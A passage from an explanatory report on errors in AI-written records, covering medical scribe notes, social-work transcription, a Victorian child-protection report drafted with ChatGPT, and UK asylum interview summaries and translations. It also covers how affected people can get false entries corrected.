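| Family history | The mother's mother had cancer | The mother had cancer |
| Examination | A telephone call, with no examination | Examination findings |
| Allergy | An inaudible answer | An aspirin allergy |

The false allergy could have done great harm because the patient had chest pain. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, but might withhold it if the record lists an allergy to it.

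Invented examinations came from ten telephone consultations and two of the products. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note described the rash as if someone had looked at it. The family-history error came from a single consultation, so it shows that such an error can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

Some of these mistakes may have come from misheard words. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet with a similar name. The two products that worked from audio also had far more errors per note than the third, which used a written transcript. Fox and colleagues do not rank the products on this basis, because they differ in other ways.

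None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would have supplied the name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The larger uncertainty is how strictly to judge a candidate error. Fox and colleagues told the two checking models to reject a candidate if they could defend rejecting it at all. They then gave one of the models 1,295 of the candidates again and told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. In this sample, the proportion of notes with an error rose from 27.8% under the strict panel to 96.5% under the lenient instruction.

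Clinicians leaned towards the lenient view. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates mixed in with these to be genuine errors. Either the strict count leaves out many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected one.

The study also allows a rough test of whether errors occur independently or cluster in certain notes. The notes averaged 1.09 confirmed findings each. If these had been spread at random, two-thirds of the notes would have had at least one, but only 31.3% did. Much of the difference comes from double counting, because several searches could find the same error. The researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, which would affect 37% of notes if spread at random, fairly close to the actual share. A cruder way of merging duplicates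 gives between 352 and 529 distinct errors, which implies stronger clustering.

Such differences in method help explain why published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### Notes written by people

How alarming a 31% error rate is depends partly on how accurate doctors' own notes are. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions. Notes from their best model set-up averaged about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions, and they conclude that a carefully tuned model can make fewer errors than people. The two studies used different reviewers and definitions, so the comparison is loose. In one of Asgari and colleagues' own experiments, clinicians'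 notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

In other comparisons, people did better. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. In another study they cite, blinded raters compared eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases, and scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. An older comparison, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, rated AI summaries below physicians' for both correctness (4.52 against 4.90 out of 5) and patient safety (4.06 against 4.50).

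Human notes contain many errors, and the evidence that AI notes contain fewer comes mainly from one company's tuned prompts. The claim that AI notes are fuller is also doubtful, given how much the models left out. The kind of error matters as well as the average number. A tired doctor may forget to write down a negative finding, but is less likely than a model to record a physical examination of a patient who was on the telephone. A colleague who reads the note later has no reason to suspect such an error.

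### Transcription in social work

Social workers use similar tools to record visits and draft assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found that 85 local authorities were using them for social care, according to the British charity CARE (2026). CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on care law, reports that the institute interviewed 39 social workers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland in 2025.

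Almost all of them reported benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Parker (2026) writes in the institute's *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care. The tools can also help accuracy, because a social worker who isn't typing can listen and notice more.

The institute also warned that the tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences. In the most serious example CARE reports, records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. Such a warning changes the assessment and can prompt an urgent intervention, and later readers may treat the person as a suicide risk for years. If the person is a parent, it could count as evidence that their child is unsafe at home.

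Interviews can't show how often this happens or how many decisions it has changed. The local authorities' own evaluations don't show this either, because they concentrate on efficiency rather than the effect on people who receive care. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, adds that the interviewed social workers differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who should check them.

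### A doll in a child-protection report

The best-documented case in social care comes from the Australian state of Victoria. In 2023 a child-protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court, which had to decide whether a young child required protection. The parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child.

*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, describes the worst error. The worker's report said that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the doll among the parents' strengths, as evidence that they gave the child "age-appropriate toys". The same passage described violent and sexually deviant behaviour only as "alleged misconduct".

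The report presented a sign of danger as a sign of good care. Unlike an invented scan or a wrong dose, this error involved a real detail. The child did have the doll, so someone checking each fact against the case file might have passed the sentence. Anyone who compared the two passages could have seen the contradiction, but the team manager signed off the report and it went to the court.

About a week later, a lawyer for the department noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. OVIC found that the report had understated the risk to the child, but that the errors did not change the decisions of the department or the court. The court had already removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders.

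The worker admitted using ChatGPT and claimed to have checked its output. The commissioner could not see the prompts and had to infer from the text which passages came from the chatbot. A departmental review of one year's cases in the worker's wider unit found 100 with signs of possible ChatGPT use. These are cases of suspected use, not known errors, but they suggest that the report was unlikely to be the only one. The commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child-protection staff until November 2026.

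### Summaries of asylum interviews

An asylum interview can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. In 2024 the UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises these transcripts for the officials who decide claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. A sample of decisions showed no effect on quality.

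Technical specialists read all the summaries and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before the officials saw any. The pilot therefore can't show how a faulty summary would affect an official's decision. The time saving is also smaller than it looks if a specialist has to read every summary first.

Campaigners and the Home Office disagree about what the 9% means. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* quotes the campaign group Foxglove, which called for a halt because of errors "nearly 10 per cent of the time". The same performance could sound excellent if measured per sentence. If a summary had 30 sentences with independent errors, 9% per summary would be about 0.3% per sentence. The rate per summary matters more to the claimant, because one official decides the claim with one summary.

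Critics also often quote the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. This is much weaker evidence, because only 26 people answered the survey and the 23% represents six of them.

The summaries also gave no references to the transcript. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some said they saved little time because of this. Page references would make a single fact quick to check, but officials would still have to read the whole transcript to find an omission.

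In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, the minister Norris described the summary tool as piloted. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* describes it as now entering the asylum process.

### One changed word

Asylum claimants often have few documents, so officials and judges compare what each claimant says at different times. They tend to judge whether an account is true or invented by whether its versions agree. A translation error in only one version can therefore make a true account look false.

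Boing Boing's *AI translation puts asylum seekers in jeopardy* (2023) retells one such case from the magazine *Rest of World*. A US court refused asylum to a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan because her written application did not match her interviews. The translator Uma Mirkhail reviewed the papers in 2020 and found that the mismatch came from an automated translation tool, which had changed "I" to "we" in the woman's statement, according to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database.

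The small change from "I hid in the cellar" to "we hid in the cellar" adds people to the event. If the woman had told an interviewer that she was alone, the application would contradict her. An official might then ask who the others were and why she had not mentioned them, and she would have no answer because they never existed.

In another case, a woman fleeing her abusive father called him "mi jefe", which is colloquial Spanish for a father but literally means "my boss". A translation app translated this as "boss", and the authorities turned down her application, Futurism reports. The error makes a claim about family violence read like a dispute at work, and any later mention of her father would seem to introduce a second abuser or a new story.

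Context also gives examples of names translated as months, wrong time frames and mixed-up pronouns. The risk of a false contradiction grows with the number of details that officials compare. If two accounts each contain 20 details, and each detail has a 1% chance of being mistranslated, the chance of at least one false contradiction is about 33%, even if the claimant's memory is perfect.

These cases come mainly from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of human translators that competes with such tools, and the news reports do not include the court files. The cases date from 2023 or earlier, and some of the tools were probably dedicated translation programs rather than chatbots, so the cases illustrate how an error does harm but not how often current models make one. Human interpreters make mistakes too, but Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that summaries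 carry an extra risk when the interviewee's first language is not English. The summary can then add errors to any made in interpretation.

### Getting a false entry corrected

In the UK and the EU, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them and have inaccurate data corrected. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and up to two more if the request is complex. It must usually tell anyone it has sent the data to about the correction. Mr Hale could therefore ask his clinic to correct the 15 mg and to inform any hospital that received the summary. If the clinic refused, he could complain to the data protection regulator or go to court. American patients can ask a provider to amend their record and, if it refuses, add a statement of disagreement.

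Clinics often keep the original entry and attach a correction, because later readers may need to know what earlier treatment relied on. They correct facts more readily than opinions, since a wrong dose or a physical examination listed in the notes of a telephone call is easier to disprove than a sentence such as "the patient seemed confused". The best evidence is the recording or transcript. Anyone who suspects an error should ask for it early, because once the clinic has deleted it, the patient has only their memory to set against a signed note.

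A parent in care proceedings can also dispute a report in court, through a lawyer if they have one. That safeguard would have given little protection in the Victorian case, because the sentence about the toys helped the parents and endangered a young child, who could not have read the report.

In Britain, asylum claimants can generally obtain the record of their interview, send in corrections and, after a refusal, present a new translation on appeal. But SOAS reports that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI tools, so they may not know there is a summary to correct. The Home Office can also withhold some personal data if disclosing it would harm immigration control. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports on a legal opinion that could help applicants challenge decisions in which officials used the tools. According to the opinion, the tools write new text instead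 of just organising the existing evidence. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation and for remedies for applicants already affected.

Timing matters more in asylum cases than in most others, because a claimant who corrects the mistranslated "we" only after a refusal may seem to be changing her story. Her strongest evidence is the statement in her own language, which a second translator can compare with the English.
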